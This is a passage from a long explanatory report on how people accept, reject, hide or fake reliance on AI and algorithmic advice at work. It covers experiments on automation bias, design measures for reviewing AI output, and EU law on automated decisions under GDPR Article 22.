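In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers told participants how far off a model was on average and let them choose between its forecasts and their own. If they chose the model's forecasts, some participants had to use them unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits.

| What participants could change if they chose the model | Chose it: students' test scores, in a laboratory | Chose it: airline passengers, online | Chose it: students' test scores, online |
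|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% | 47% |
| Any forecast, by up to 10 points (5 ranks for airlines) | 76% | 75% | 71% |
| Any forecast, by up to 5 points | – | – | 71% |
| Any forecast, by up to 2 points | – | – | 68% |
| 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | 77% | – |

People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to two points chose it nearly as often as those who could adjust them by ten. The model's forecasts of test scores were off by 17.5 points on average, so a two-point change could correct almost none of the error, and participants used only 1.3 of the two points. More freedom could also reduce accuracy. In the airline task, the group that could replace ten forecasts was no more accurate than the group that could change none, although far more of its members had chosen the model.

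In a final experiment, participants used the model for ten forecasts and then learned how they had done. Those who could adjust its forecasts were more satisfied, more tolerant of its errors and more willing to keep using it.

A company with a good sales model could apply this by letting each manager adjust the forecast by a few per cent. The same approach is poorly suited to reviewing recommendations about staff. Participants returned to the model because they had some control over it, and nothing in the procedure taught them when it was wrong. A reviewer who can make only minor changes may feel better about the software and still approve its worst recommendations.

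### People who prefer advice from an algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found what looks like the opposite of rejection, with people relying more on advice they thought came from an algorithm. In one of its experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The man weighed 164 pounds. The weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance people moved from their first guess toward the estimate, was 0.45 when they thought an algorithm had produced it and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 183 pounds would move to 174 in the first case and 177 in the second.

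People also preferred algorithmic advice when they forecast the popularity of songs, and even when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers expected people to be averse to the algorithm's advice.

The two sets of experiments mostly agree once differences in their participants' experience and in their comparisons are considered. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who hadn't seen any results chose the model more often than the human. Aversion appeared in those who had watched the model make mistakes, which Logg's participants had not. Logg and colleagues also mostly compared an algorithm with another adviser, while the admissions game usually compared it with the participant's own judgement. A person who moves 45% of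 the way towards an algorithm's figure still gives her own guess slightly more weight, so she can prefer algorithms to other people and still prefer her own judgement to either. When Logg and colleagues had participants choose between an algorithm and their own estimate, the preference for the algorithm weakened.

People's preference for algorithms also weakened with experience. Seventy national security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. The group is small, but it resembles managers more than online volunteers do. A manager judging her own staff has experience, an opinion of her own, and probably some memory of the software's mistakes, all of which weaken people's preference for algorithms.

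Newer evidence doesn't settle which tendency is more common. In the 2026 experiment on charitable giving, people preferred a language model's advice to a person's. *In Praise of Computation* asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings and found them about equally divided. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others ignored the information.

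### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied hiring at 15 firms that had begun testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The test marked each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the colour but could hire whom they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer.

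The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired someone with a worse colour rating while an applicant with a better one went unhired. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, cites the study as evidence that professionals underuse such recommendations. Collins drew the same lesson from the recruiter experiment.

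Suppose two managers each hire 100 people from similar pools. One always follows the test's colour ratings, and her employees stay 100 days on average. The other makes 20 exceptions. If he makes them because he notices something the test misses, those 20 hires should stay longer than the people he passed over would have, and his average should rise above 100. If his average falls to 96, those 20 hires stayed about 80 days on average.

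That average could come from ten people who stayed 120 days and ten who stayed 40. Half his exceptions would then have been good, and a rule against exceptions would prevent those as well as the bad ones. So the study can show that managers' exceptions were worse on average than following the test, but not that any particular exception was a mistake or that no manager has useful information.

Exceptions to the test's recommendations weren't randomly assigned. A manager whose site has unpopular night shifts may lose her green applicants to other employers and then struggle to keep the yellow ones she hires. Hiring records alone would make her look like someone who ignores the test. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing green applicants who were passed over but hired later with the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. The green applicants stayed longer.

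Employers care about more than how long a hire stays. A manager might prefer someone quick who leaves after six months to someone slow who stays for a year. The researchers had hourly output for some of the workers and found no sign that exceptions made up for shorter stays by being more productive. Tenure data also don't measure fairness. Jobindex's recruiters, for example, gave women more equal chances than the AI alone would have.

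The managers in the test were also filling many similar jobs, where a statistical pattern is most useful. The sales manager hires one account executive at a time. Her knowledge of the job may be more useful than a call-centre manager's impression of one applicant among hundreds, though the evidence on national security professionals gives her reason to doubt it. A firm could find out by recording a reason for each exception and checking which reasons go with good hires.

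### Workers who depart from instructions

Unlike a manager whose employer lets her overrule a hiring test, a warehouse worker who packs an order differently from what the screen shows may be breaking a rule. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied packers at warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm prescribes which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. Packers departed from the prescription for 5.8% of packages, and doing so slowed packing.

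The researchers distinguished two causes. Sometimes the packer had information that the algorithm lacked and used it to find a better solution. For example, a soft item may fold into a smaller space than its listed measurements suggest. At other times, the prescribed arrangement was too fiddly to carry out, so the packer used a larger box. The algorithm was designed to fill boxes as tightly as possible and didn't account for how hard they would be to pack.

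Sun and colleagues then used packers' departures from the instructions to improve the algorithm. They predicted which packages packers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In an experiment that randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm, the new one reduced the share of these packages that packers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut their average packing time by 4.5%. Packers still switched boxes for nearly a quarter of these packages, so the predictions captured only part of why they switch.

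Delivery drivers may not have much freedom to reject AI advice. *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (Enriquez, 2026) describes a 2019 post by an Amazon driver in an employee chat. The route software had given him a delivery route with no way in and no way out. If he ignored it and delivered the package, he would get an automatic citation on his file. If he obeyed, he would drive in circles and never deliver it. Over the next week, other drivers added nearly a hundred similar problems. Enriquez, a sociologist who has studied work at Amazon and Uber, says that software often sent workers along closed roads or over bridges that cars can't use.

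People who have had trouble are more likely to post in a chat thread, so the thread can't show how often the routes were wrong. But one post is enough to show that the rule is flawed, because an automatic citation punishes a driver who avoids a closed road the same way as one who detours to buy lunch.

Rejecting AI advice is justified if the person has good reason at the time to expect a better result than following it would give. The driver was therefore justified in ignoring an impossible route. A participant who had just seen the airline model make half as much error as he did had no good reason to trust himself over the model, even if his forecast later turned out to be closer by luck. The packer who used a larger box is harder to judge, because he used more cardboard but saved time and effort. If the company values the time and effort more than the cardboard, the instruction was wrong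 and he was right to depart from it.

Penalties also make it harder for an employer to learn when the software is wrong. Drivers who follow bad routes to avoid citations leave a record of few departures, so the software looks accurate. Enriquez argues that workers need to be able to override the software without penalty. The employer would benefit too, because it could compare the results of overrides with the results of obeying the software.

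### When the boss can see who follows the AI

People may also reject advice to protect their reputation. Almog tested this in July 2025 by hiring 450 US freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort images into categories. The freelancers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. They earned $10, and Almog's firm would use a human resources specialist's ratings to help choose 30% of them to invite back at double the pay.

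One group of workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy. Another knew that the specialist would also see how often they had changed their answer after seeing the AI's. Almog told both groups that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate each worker would be if they repeated the task with the same AI.

Workers switched to the AI's recommendation in 30.5% of cases when the switch was private and 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when they were observed. Observed workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better. They also were no better at choosing which recommendations to accept.

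These figures mean that for every 100 images, workers switched to the AI's answer 4.3 fewer times and got 2.7 fewer answers right. That is about 0.6 fewer right answers for each switch they gave up, so most of the advice they rejected for the sake of appearances was good.

They had some reason to worry. Almog later had returning workers rate one another's results, with their own pay depending on the future accuracy of the person they were paired with. These raters marked people down for following the AI. Three extra switches to the AI's answer hurt a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did, but they would also have brought about two more right answers. If the specialist rated people as the workers did, following the AI more often would still have improved a worker's rating overall, so the observed group followed it less than was in their own interest.

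Almog asked some workers which quality they wanted mentioned in public feedback on their profiles. When the feedback would also reveal whether their AI use was above or below average, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled. They apparently feared looking unsure of themselves more than looking lazy or unskilled. Telling workers that the specialist already knew of their good record on the platform made no difference.

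The effect may be larger in an office, where workers have no assurance that they will be judged only on accuracy, or it may reverse. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports a 2024 experiment by the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, in which managers set bonuses for people who made decisions with AI advice. The managers gave smaller bonuses to people who departed from the advice, even when those people had put in more effort and made better decisions. A manager who doesn't understand why someone overruled the software may find it safer to reward agreement with it.

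In both experiments, who judged the worker affected whether the worker benefited from following the AI, separately from whether the AI was right. A reviewer who agrees with nearly every recommendation, or with surprisingly few, may be acting on a guess about what her boss wants to see.

### How supervisors treat people who use AI

Almog's evaluators knew how accurate each worker was, but supervisors often have to take an employee's word, and they seem less willing to do so when the employee uses AI. Meyers, Bigman and Briker ran six studies on this, published in the December 2026 issue of *The Leadership Quarterly*. In one, described by HealthDay (2026), participants supervised people hired to write social media posts and could either trust an employee's report of how long the work had taken or ask for verification. Participants had a 68% chance of trusting employees who had done the work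 themselves and a 24% chance of trusting those who had used AI.

Supervisors asked AI users for proof 76% of the time, compared with 32% for non-users. Some of the extra suspicion is reasonable. A chatbot can write a social media post in seconds, so an employee who used one and reports two hours of work has more to explain. The 24% is therefore partly a judgement about hours, and is only weak evidence of whether supervisors thought the posts were bad.

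Lower trust in employees who used ChatGPT went with lower ratings of their performance and suitability for promotion, according to People Matters' *Employees who use ChatGPT may be trusted less by managers*. Outside the experiments, the researchers found that academics supervising graduate students trusted them less the more widely the students used AI. This is a correlation, and the supervisors may have had other reasons to distrust those students. Supervisors who used AI themselves were not consistently more forgiving.

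The employer's position on AI mattered more. The penalty was about as large when the company had no policy as when it banned AI. People Matters reports that the penalty was no longer statistically significant when the company explicitly encouraged AI, while HealthDay reports that it shrank but didn't disappear. Both can be true if the remaining penalty was small enough to be due to chance.

Some people will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), 491 online participants could give up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had done an earlier task with or without a language model. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of those who had relied on the model entirely. The participants were anonymous strangers in a game built around punishment, so the figure is a poor guide to how colleagues behave, but it does suggest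 that people may act on the disapproval they express in surveys.

### Hiding AI use and faking it

An employee who says she used a chatbot for a report can expect less trust than if her supervisor assumed she wrote it herself. She does better to keep quiet, provided nobody finds out. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes this finding, which comes from 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell even among people who use AI themselves, and Reimann said it also fell among those very familiar with AI.

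In a survey of over 17,000 workers by Slack, a workplace messaging company, 48% preferred to hide their AI use from their managers, according to Ynetnews' *Half of employees hide their use of AI from managers*. They worried that they would seem lazy or less competent, and that managers would fill the time they saved with more work.

Other employees exaggerate their use of AI. Enriquez interviewed 50 middle managers over eight months from spring 2025. They described a weak job market and executives who wanted to hear that AI was working. Some wrote an error-free draft themselves and pretended it came from an AI tool that had failed to produce a coherent one. Some felt they had to post on LinkedIn about exciting ways they used AI. Enriquez doesn't say how many of the 50 did these things, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. Her account, like that of the drivers, shows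 what can happen under pressure but not how common it is.

A JobAssist survey is consistent with this. TechRadar's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* reports that 39% of workers had drawn a manager's attention to their AI use even though they thought it hadn't helped, and 34% had held back criticism of AI because their leaders favoured it. The article doesn't give the survey's sample size.

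Workers can lose out by telling managers they used AI or by declining to exaggerate its role. Entrepreneur's *Did AI Help With the Work?* retells two cases from Business Insider. Deepak, who works in IT, told his managers that AI agents were doing his routine coding. They began crediting AI with all his good work, and his expected promotion was delayed. Aubrey, a healthcare analyst, had used Claude for a small part of a project that took her over a year. Her manager wanted her to overstate its role in a presentation to senior leaders. She didn't, and the presentation counted against her in her annual review.

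Encouraging AI use seems to reduce the distrust that makes people hide it, but it may also lead them to pretend that AI helped. The managers in Enriquez's study feigned success with AI because their executives had encouraged its use so strongly. Employers would do better to make clear that staff may use AI and may also say when it didn't help.

If managers misreport whether they used AI, the company misjudges how well its software works. Suppose one manager writes her team's performance reviews herself but credits the company's AI, while another has a chatbot write his and doesn't say so. Head office finds the reviews labelled "AI-written" more perceptive than those labelled "human-written", so it gives managers less time to check what the AI writes.

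## What makes people check AI output more carefully

Employers that want managers to catch an AI's mistakes can change the conditions managers work in, for example by allowing more time or rewarding correct decisions. They can also change how the software presents its advice. Researchers have tested both approaches and found that some measures help people tell right advice from wrong, while others only make people accept more or less of it.

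### A chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which people could consult a chatbot while answering seven reasoning questions. Each question had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Shaw and Nave used reworded questions that participants were less likely to recognise.

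The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with hidden instructions. It answered each question with either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, and a short justification. The model's age matters less than usual because the researchers controlled how often it was wrong.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could choose whether to open the chatbot. Those working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access to the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Both figures include questions on which they didn't open it. They opened it on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They rated their confidence at 77.0 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, although the chatbot was wrong about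 half the time.

The 80% overstates how many people the chatbot misled. When the chatbot was wrong, participants adopted its answer on about 42 of every 100 questions. But they were only 14 percentage points less accurate than people without it, so they would probably have gotten roughly two-thirds of those 42 wrong anyway. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that also tempt people who work alone.

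Even this unreliable chatbot helped on average. If people had treated a better or worse chatbot the same way, it would have raised their accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but still does the reasoning. The sales manager is offloading when she has a chatbot add up a year's sales, but surrendering if she asks it who should lead the team and puts down the name it gives. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice, so surrender isn't always a mistake. The term describes how little someone scrutinised an answer, whereas over-reliance means accepting a wrong one.

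However, Shaw and Nave's measure of surrender doesn't capture how carefully people checked the chatbot's answer. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted adopting its answer as surrender (73.2% of cases across the three experiments) and replacing it with the right answer as offloading (19.7%). In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer and still got the question wrong. Someone who worked out for herself that the ball cost ten cents, then saw the chatbot agree, would count as having surrendered.

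Accounts of this research give different sample sizes. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, lists 359 laboratory and 81 online participants for the first experiment, 485 for the second and 450 for the third. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) gives only a total of more than 1,300. Shaw and Nave left the 81 online participants out of the first experiment's results, so the reported results of the three experiments cover 1,294 people. They included those 81 in the pooled data, which should bring the total to 1,375, but they report 1,372.

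### Time, money and feedback

In the second experiment, everyone could use the chatbot on all but one question, and about half the participants had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the question without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others. It made people worse at finding the right answer themselves, but they didn't follow wrong answers more often (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they corrected it only 6.2% of the time under the limit, about 12 points less than without the limit.

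In the third experiment, 238 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. Another 212 got neither payment nor feedback.

| | Right without the chatbot | Right when the chatbot was right | Right when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

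Among people who opened the chatbot, payment and feedback raised the share of its wrong answers they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed more of its right answers (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they got better at telling when the chatbot was right, not simply more suspicious.

When the chatbot was wrong, paid participants still scored 19 points lower than they did without it, compared with 12 points lower for unpaid participants. The paid participants had more to lose because they had become much better at the puzzles. The unaided scores are rough, since each person answered only one question without the chatbot. The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback helped more. Feedback alone might have helped, since it showed people that the chatbot made mistakes.

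### Trust and liking for effortful thought

People who trusted AI more opened the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers. In the first experiment, someone one standard deviation above average in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. But participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

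In the first experiment, people who scored high on "need for cognition", a liking for effortful thought, were right more often when the chatbot was wrong, mainly because they opened it less. Once they opened it, they followed its wrong answers about as often as anyone else, though the pooled data suggest that they were somewhat better at correcting it. People who did well on a two-minute reasoning test were better at rejecting wrong answers in the first experiment, but not measurably so in the second.

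Wharton Executive Education warns that the people most eager to use AI may be the least likely to question it. An employer that asks volunteers to test new AI software could therefore be relying on its least sceptical staff to judge how well it works.

### When the AI is nearly always wrong

Payment had less effect in a later study. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments that asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer, and some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

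Unpaid participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with the model. They also almost never admitted that they didn't know when they had the model. In the second experiment, for example, they declined to answer 44% of the questions without it and 3% with it. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, they rated theirs at 30 out of 100 without the model and 76 with it.

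Three of the experiments paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. Declining a question cost nothing, so participants could break even by declining them all. Payment raised accuracy with the model from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a combined rise from 9% to 16%, still far below the 27% that people managed without AI. Judging by the figures from the second of these experiments, paid participants with the model lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about three cents for those without it.

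Paid participants consulted the model less often when they had the choice, and seem to have overruled it more. Because its answers were nearly always wrong, any distrust of it was likely to help, so the study can't show whether payment makes people better at recognising wrong advice. Participants also got no feedback, and thinking harder wouldn't have helped them much if they hadn't noticed a detail such as the colour of a uniform. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked the answers up.

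Three newer models tested on the same questions in July 2026 often got them right, but all three failed the hardest one. The experiments are therefore evidence of what people do when an AI tool performs badly, but not of how often that happens.

### From puzzles to decisions about staff

Shaw told Dolan that his experiments clearly demonstrate the phenomenon but don't show how people use AI in ordinary life. The puzzles differ from a manager's decision in ways that could make her more or less careful.

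A participant can solve a puzzle by thinking for a minute, but the sales manager has to look up whether her account executive's figures come from a territory he took over in a good year. That makes her decision more like the film questions, except that she has the records. She also knows her staff, so she may notice a wrong recommendation that a stranger would accept. But her software is probably wrong much less than half the time, so she has less reason to check it.

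Immediate feedback is the hardest condition to reproduce at work. An employer could give it on practice cases with known answers, but Shaw and Nave's results don't show whether better checking there would carry over to real cases.

Holding people responsible for accuracy may be closer to how offices work than paying them a 20-cent bonus. Skitka and two colleagues found in 2000 that this kind of accountability reduced over-reliance on automated aids, according to Marcoccia and colleagues. But the manager has to feel responsible for being right rather than for looking independent. The freelancers in Almog's study became less accurate when the person rating them could see how often they had followed the AI.

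### Why rejecting more advice can lower accuracy

Suppose an AI makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 80 are right. The table shows how four reviewers would do.

| Reviewer | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Rejects one in five at random | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 |
| Rejects two in five at random | 48 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 56 |
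| Rejects one in ten right and half the wrong | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |

If 20 of an AI's 100 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who reject one in five at random will, on average, catch four mistakes. If a measure leads them to reject two in five at random, they will catch eight, but they will also reject 16 more right recommendations. An employer that counted only the mistakes caught would think the measure had worked, but extra rejections raise accuracy only if more than half of them are of wrong recommendations.

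In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants rejected 30.5% of the AI's recommendations, and about two-thirds of the rejected recommendations were correct. Accepting every recommendation would have given 75% accuracy, but the four groups reached only 62% to 67%.

Measures are better judged by whether they widen the gap between the share of wrong advice people reject and the share of right advice they reject. Researchers call the ability to tell right advice from wrong "discrimination". In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the gap was about 8 percentage points without payment and feedback and 35 with them. None of the ways of presenting advice described below widened the gap that much in these studies.

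### Deciding before seeing the advice

Software can withhold its recommendation until the manager has recorded her own, which makes her think about the case and lets her see whether the software disagrees. It can also make her consider why its recommendation might be wrong before she accepts it. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and compulsory pauses serve the same purpose.

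According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, forcing measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in single decisions. But the review also cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the AI's biasing effect. They failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

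These measures take time, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. A busy manager who has to decide before seeing the AI's advice could just type in a guess. She may also stick to her first answer and reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. A fall in over-reliance therefore doesn't by itself show that deciding first helps people tell right advice from wrong.

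Shaw recommends forming one's own answer before asking the AI when skills or critical thinking matter, but his experiments didn't test this. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, many participants gave up correct answers when several AIs disagreed with them, even though everyone had decided first.

### Explanations

*AI Watchdog* describes five earlier studies with 731 participants in which AI explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Checking a finished crossword against its clues, for example, is much easier than solving it. But an explanation that says an employee "shows strong leadership potential" saves a manager no work, because she would have to review his whole record to check it.

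In the used-car experiment, explanations led participants to accept right advice more often but not to correct wrong advice more often. Their accuracy rose by about three points, roughly the gain expected if they had agreed with the AI five points more often whether it was right or not. If the AI had usually been wrong, the same increase in agreement would have lowered accuracy.

Explanations can therefore improve decisions without helping anyone find mistakes. They also take time to read, and sources may work better. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations raised trust in suggestions whether they were right or wrong, while sources encouraged people to accept right suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. For example, the software could tell the sales manager that the account executive's sales rose by a third and link to the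 record, where she would see when he took over the territory.

### An AI that declines to answer

Software can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 recommendations right, but only ten of the 20 it rates least certain. If it withholds those 20, then 70 of the remaining 80 are right. A manager who accepts all 80 and gets 14 of the other 20 decisions right on her own makes 84 right decisions, compared with 80 if she had accepted all 100 recommendations. She does better because the software leaves out its least reliable advice, even though she is no better at spotting mistakes.

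This works only if people still take the advice that remains. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 online participants made eight personal-finance decisions, choosing an option each time before seeing the AI's response. For about half of them, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle four decisions. The others got advice on all eight. The researchers compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone got advice.

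Among the 30% or so who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% switched if the AI had sometimes stayed silent and 38.2% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. How skilled people thought they were mattered, but how well they actually did before seeing advice made no detectable difference.

Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires people who trust their own judgement, because they have to weigh each recommendation against what they already believe. The self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined to advise (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But the researchers estimate that this explains only about two percentage points of the 15-point increase in acceptance, so something else probably contributed. The AI that always advised also made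 two recommendations that often told people to swap one good option for another, which may have seemed pointless, although the researchers found no sign that disagreement itself put people off.

The experiment did not test whether people catch errors, because the AI's advice was always sound and accepting more of it could do no harm. The AI declined to give advice at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was likely to help. With real software, a manager might take each recommendation as a sign of the system's confidence, and so check less. A less confident manager would also have to decide without help on the cases that are hardest for the software.

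### Asking several AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba also gave some participants three or five AI advisers instead of one. The advisers' predictions often differed. With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose on two of the three tasks, from 70.6% to 73.7% for predicting income and from about 64% to 68% for predicting whether someone would want a second date. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

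People relied far more on three advisers who agreed than on a majority of two. The table covers only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to a right majority: all three agreed | Switched to a right majority: one dissented | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: all three agreed | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: one dissented |
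|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Second date | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When the AIs on a panel all agreed, people were more likely to follow their advice, whether it was right or wrong. The two shares in the table add up to more than 100% only if people can tell right advice from wrong. The sums were 111%, 96% and 91% when all three AIs agreed, and 106%, 106% and 102% when one dissented. So unanimity didn't consistently help people judge individual cases.

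Panels of AIs that agreed were right more often, so it made sense for people to follow them more in those cases. This is an advantage over a single adviser, but it depends on the AIs making different mistakes. Tsuchiya and Baba chose their AIs with this in mind, but three chatbots reading the same personnel file may make the same mistakes.

When five AI advisers split three to two, participants were no more accurate than before they had seen any advice, and their confidence fell significantly on two of the three tasks. Some said that conflicting advice confused them. When only one of the five disagreed, participants were less likely to follow the majority on two tasks, but their accuracy still improved. In a further group of 88 participants, giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational style made no difference to accuracy or reliance, although it made the advice seem more useful on the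 dating task.

### Advice split by source of evidence

A single AI can also give a separate judgment for each kind of evidence. In the used-car experiment, GPT-5.1 judged each asking price three times, using the photographs, the car's specifications, and then both. Some of the 240 participants saw only the combined verdict, while others saw all three. Showing all three was meant to help people accept the advice when the photographs and specifications led to the same verdict, and look more closely when they didn't.

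The extra verdicts mainly made people agree with the AI more often. They accepted more of the right advice (74.7% compared with 69.8%) and corrected less of the wrong advice (35.8% compared with 41.9%). Overall accuracy rose by about two points, which could be chance. People still rejected wrong advice more often than right advice, but the gap shrank from 12 points to about 10. The effect came from cars whose photographs and specifications agreed. When the two conflicted, seeing the conflict didn't change people's decisions.

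The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its sources agreed. Agreement therefore didn't show whether the AI was right, but participants treated it as proof. Agreement might be a better guide in ordinary use, as it was with Tsuchiya and Baba's panels, but people need to know whether it is. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining the conflict and what it means for the AI's reliability.

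Splitting advice into parts may help more if people can check the parts. *AI Watchdog* describes research in which people verified a data analysis better when the software broke it into steps and assumptions that they could edit. The sales manager would learn little from seeing that separate ratings for sales and for colleagues' feedback agreed, because both could reflect the same good territory. If the software stated that it had assumed equal territories, she would know what to look up.

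## What the law counts as human review

If the sales manager signs the promotion form without reading it, her employer should care whether she or the software made the decision, even if she doesn't. Several laws place duties on employers whose software makes the decision, and lift some of those duties when a person makes it. An employer that wants to avoid those duties needs its managers to do more than sign, and how much more depends on which law applies.

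### The European rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing". It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, described the article as a prohibition in principle, so an employer can break it even if no worker complains.

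An employer may let software decide only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. It doesn't cover the promotion if the sales manager weighs the software's recommendation against what she knows and then decides. Her signature alone isn't enough, though. Guidelines from European data protection authorities, which Metikoš (2023) summarises in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, require that the review be more than a symbolic act and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision.

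### When the score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

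The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the score would be treated as a preparatory step and Article 22 would not cover it. The applicant might then be unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

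Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that having people involved at the banks didn't help, since they followed the score nearly every time. The CJEU treated the score as the decision and considered the banks' behaviour only as evidence of how strongly the score affected applicants. It didn't examine how carefully the people at the banks worked.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells hiring software, if employers reject nearly everyone the software gives a low score. But the judgment was about credit, and part of its reasoning depended on a separate company producing the score. An employer that builds its own software would face the more direct question of whether its managers made the decision.

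How often people follow a score is also an imperfect test of how carefully they review it. Suppose software marks 200 applicants as unsuitable and the employer rejects 196 of them. The recruiter may have read every file and found four mistakes, or may have kept four applicants at random. The CJEU set no percentage above which a decision-maker draws "strongly" on a score, so an employer with accurate software and careful recruiters can't be sure whether a court would find that it relies too heavily on the software.

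### The Uber and Ola drivers

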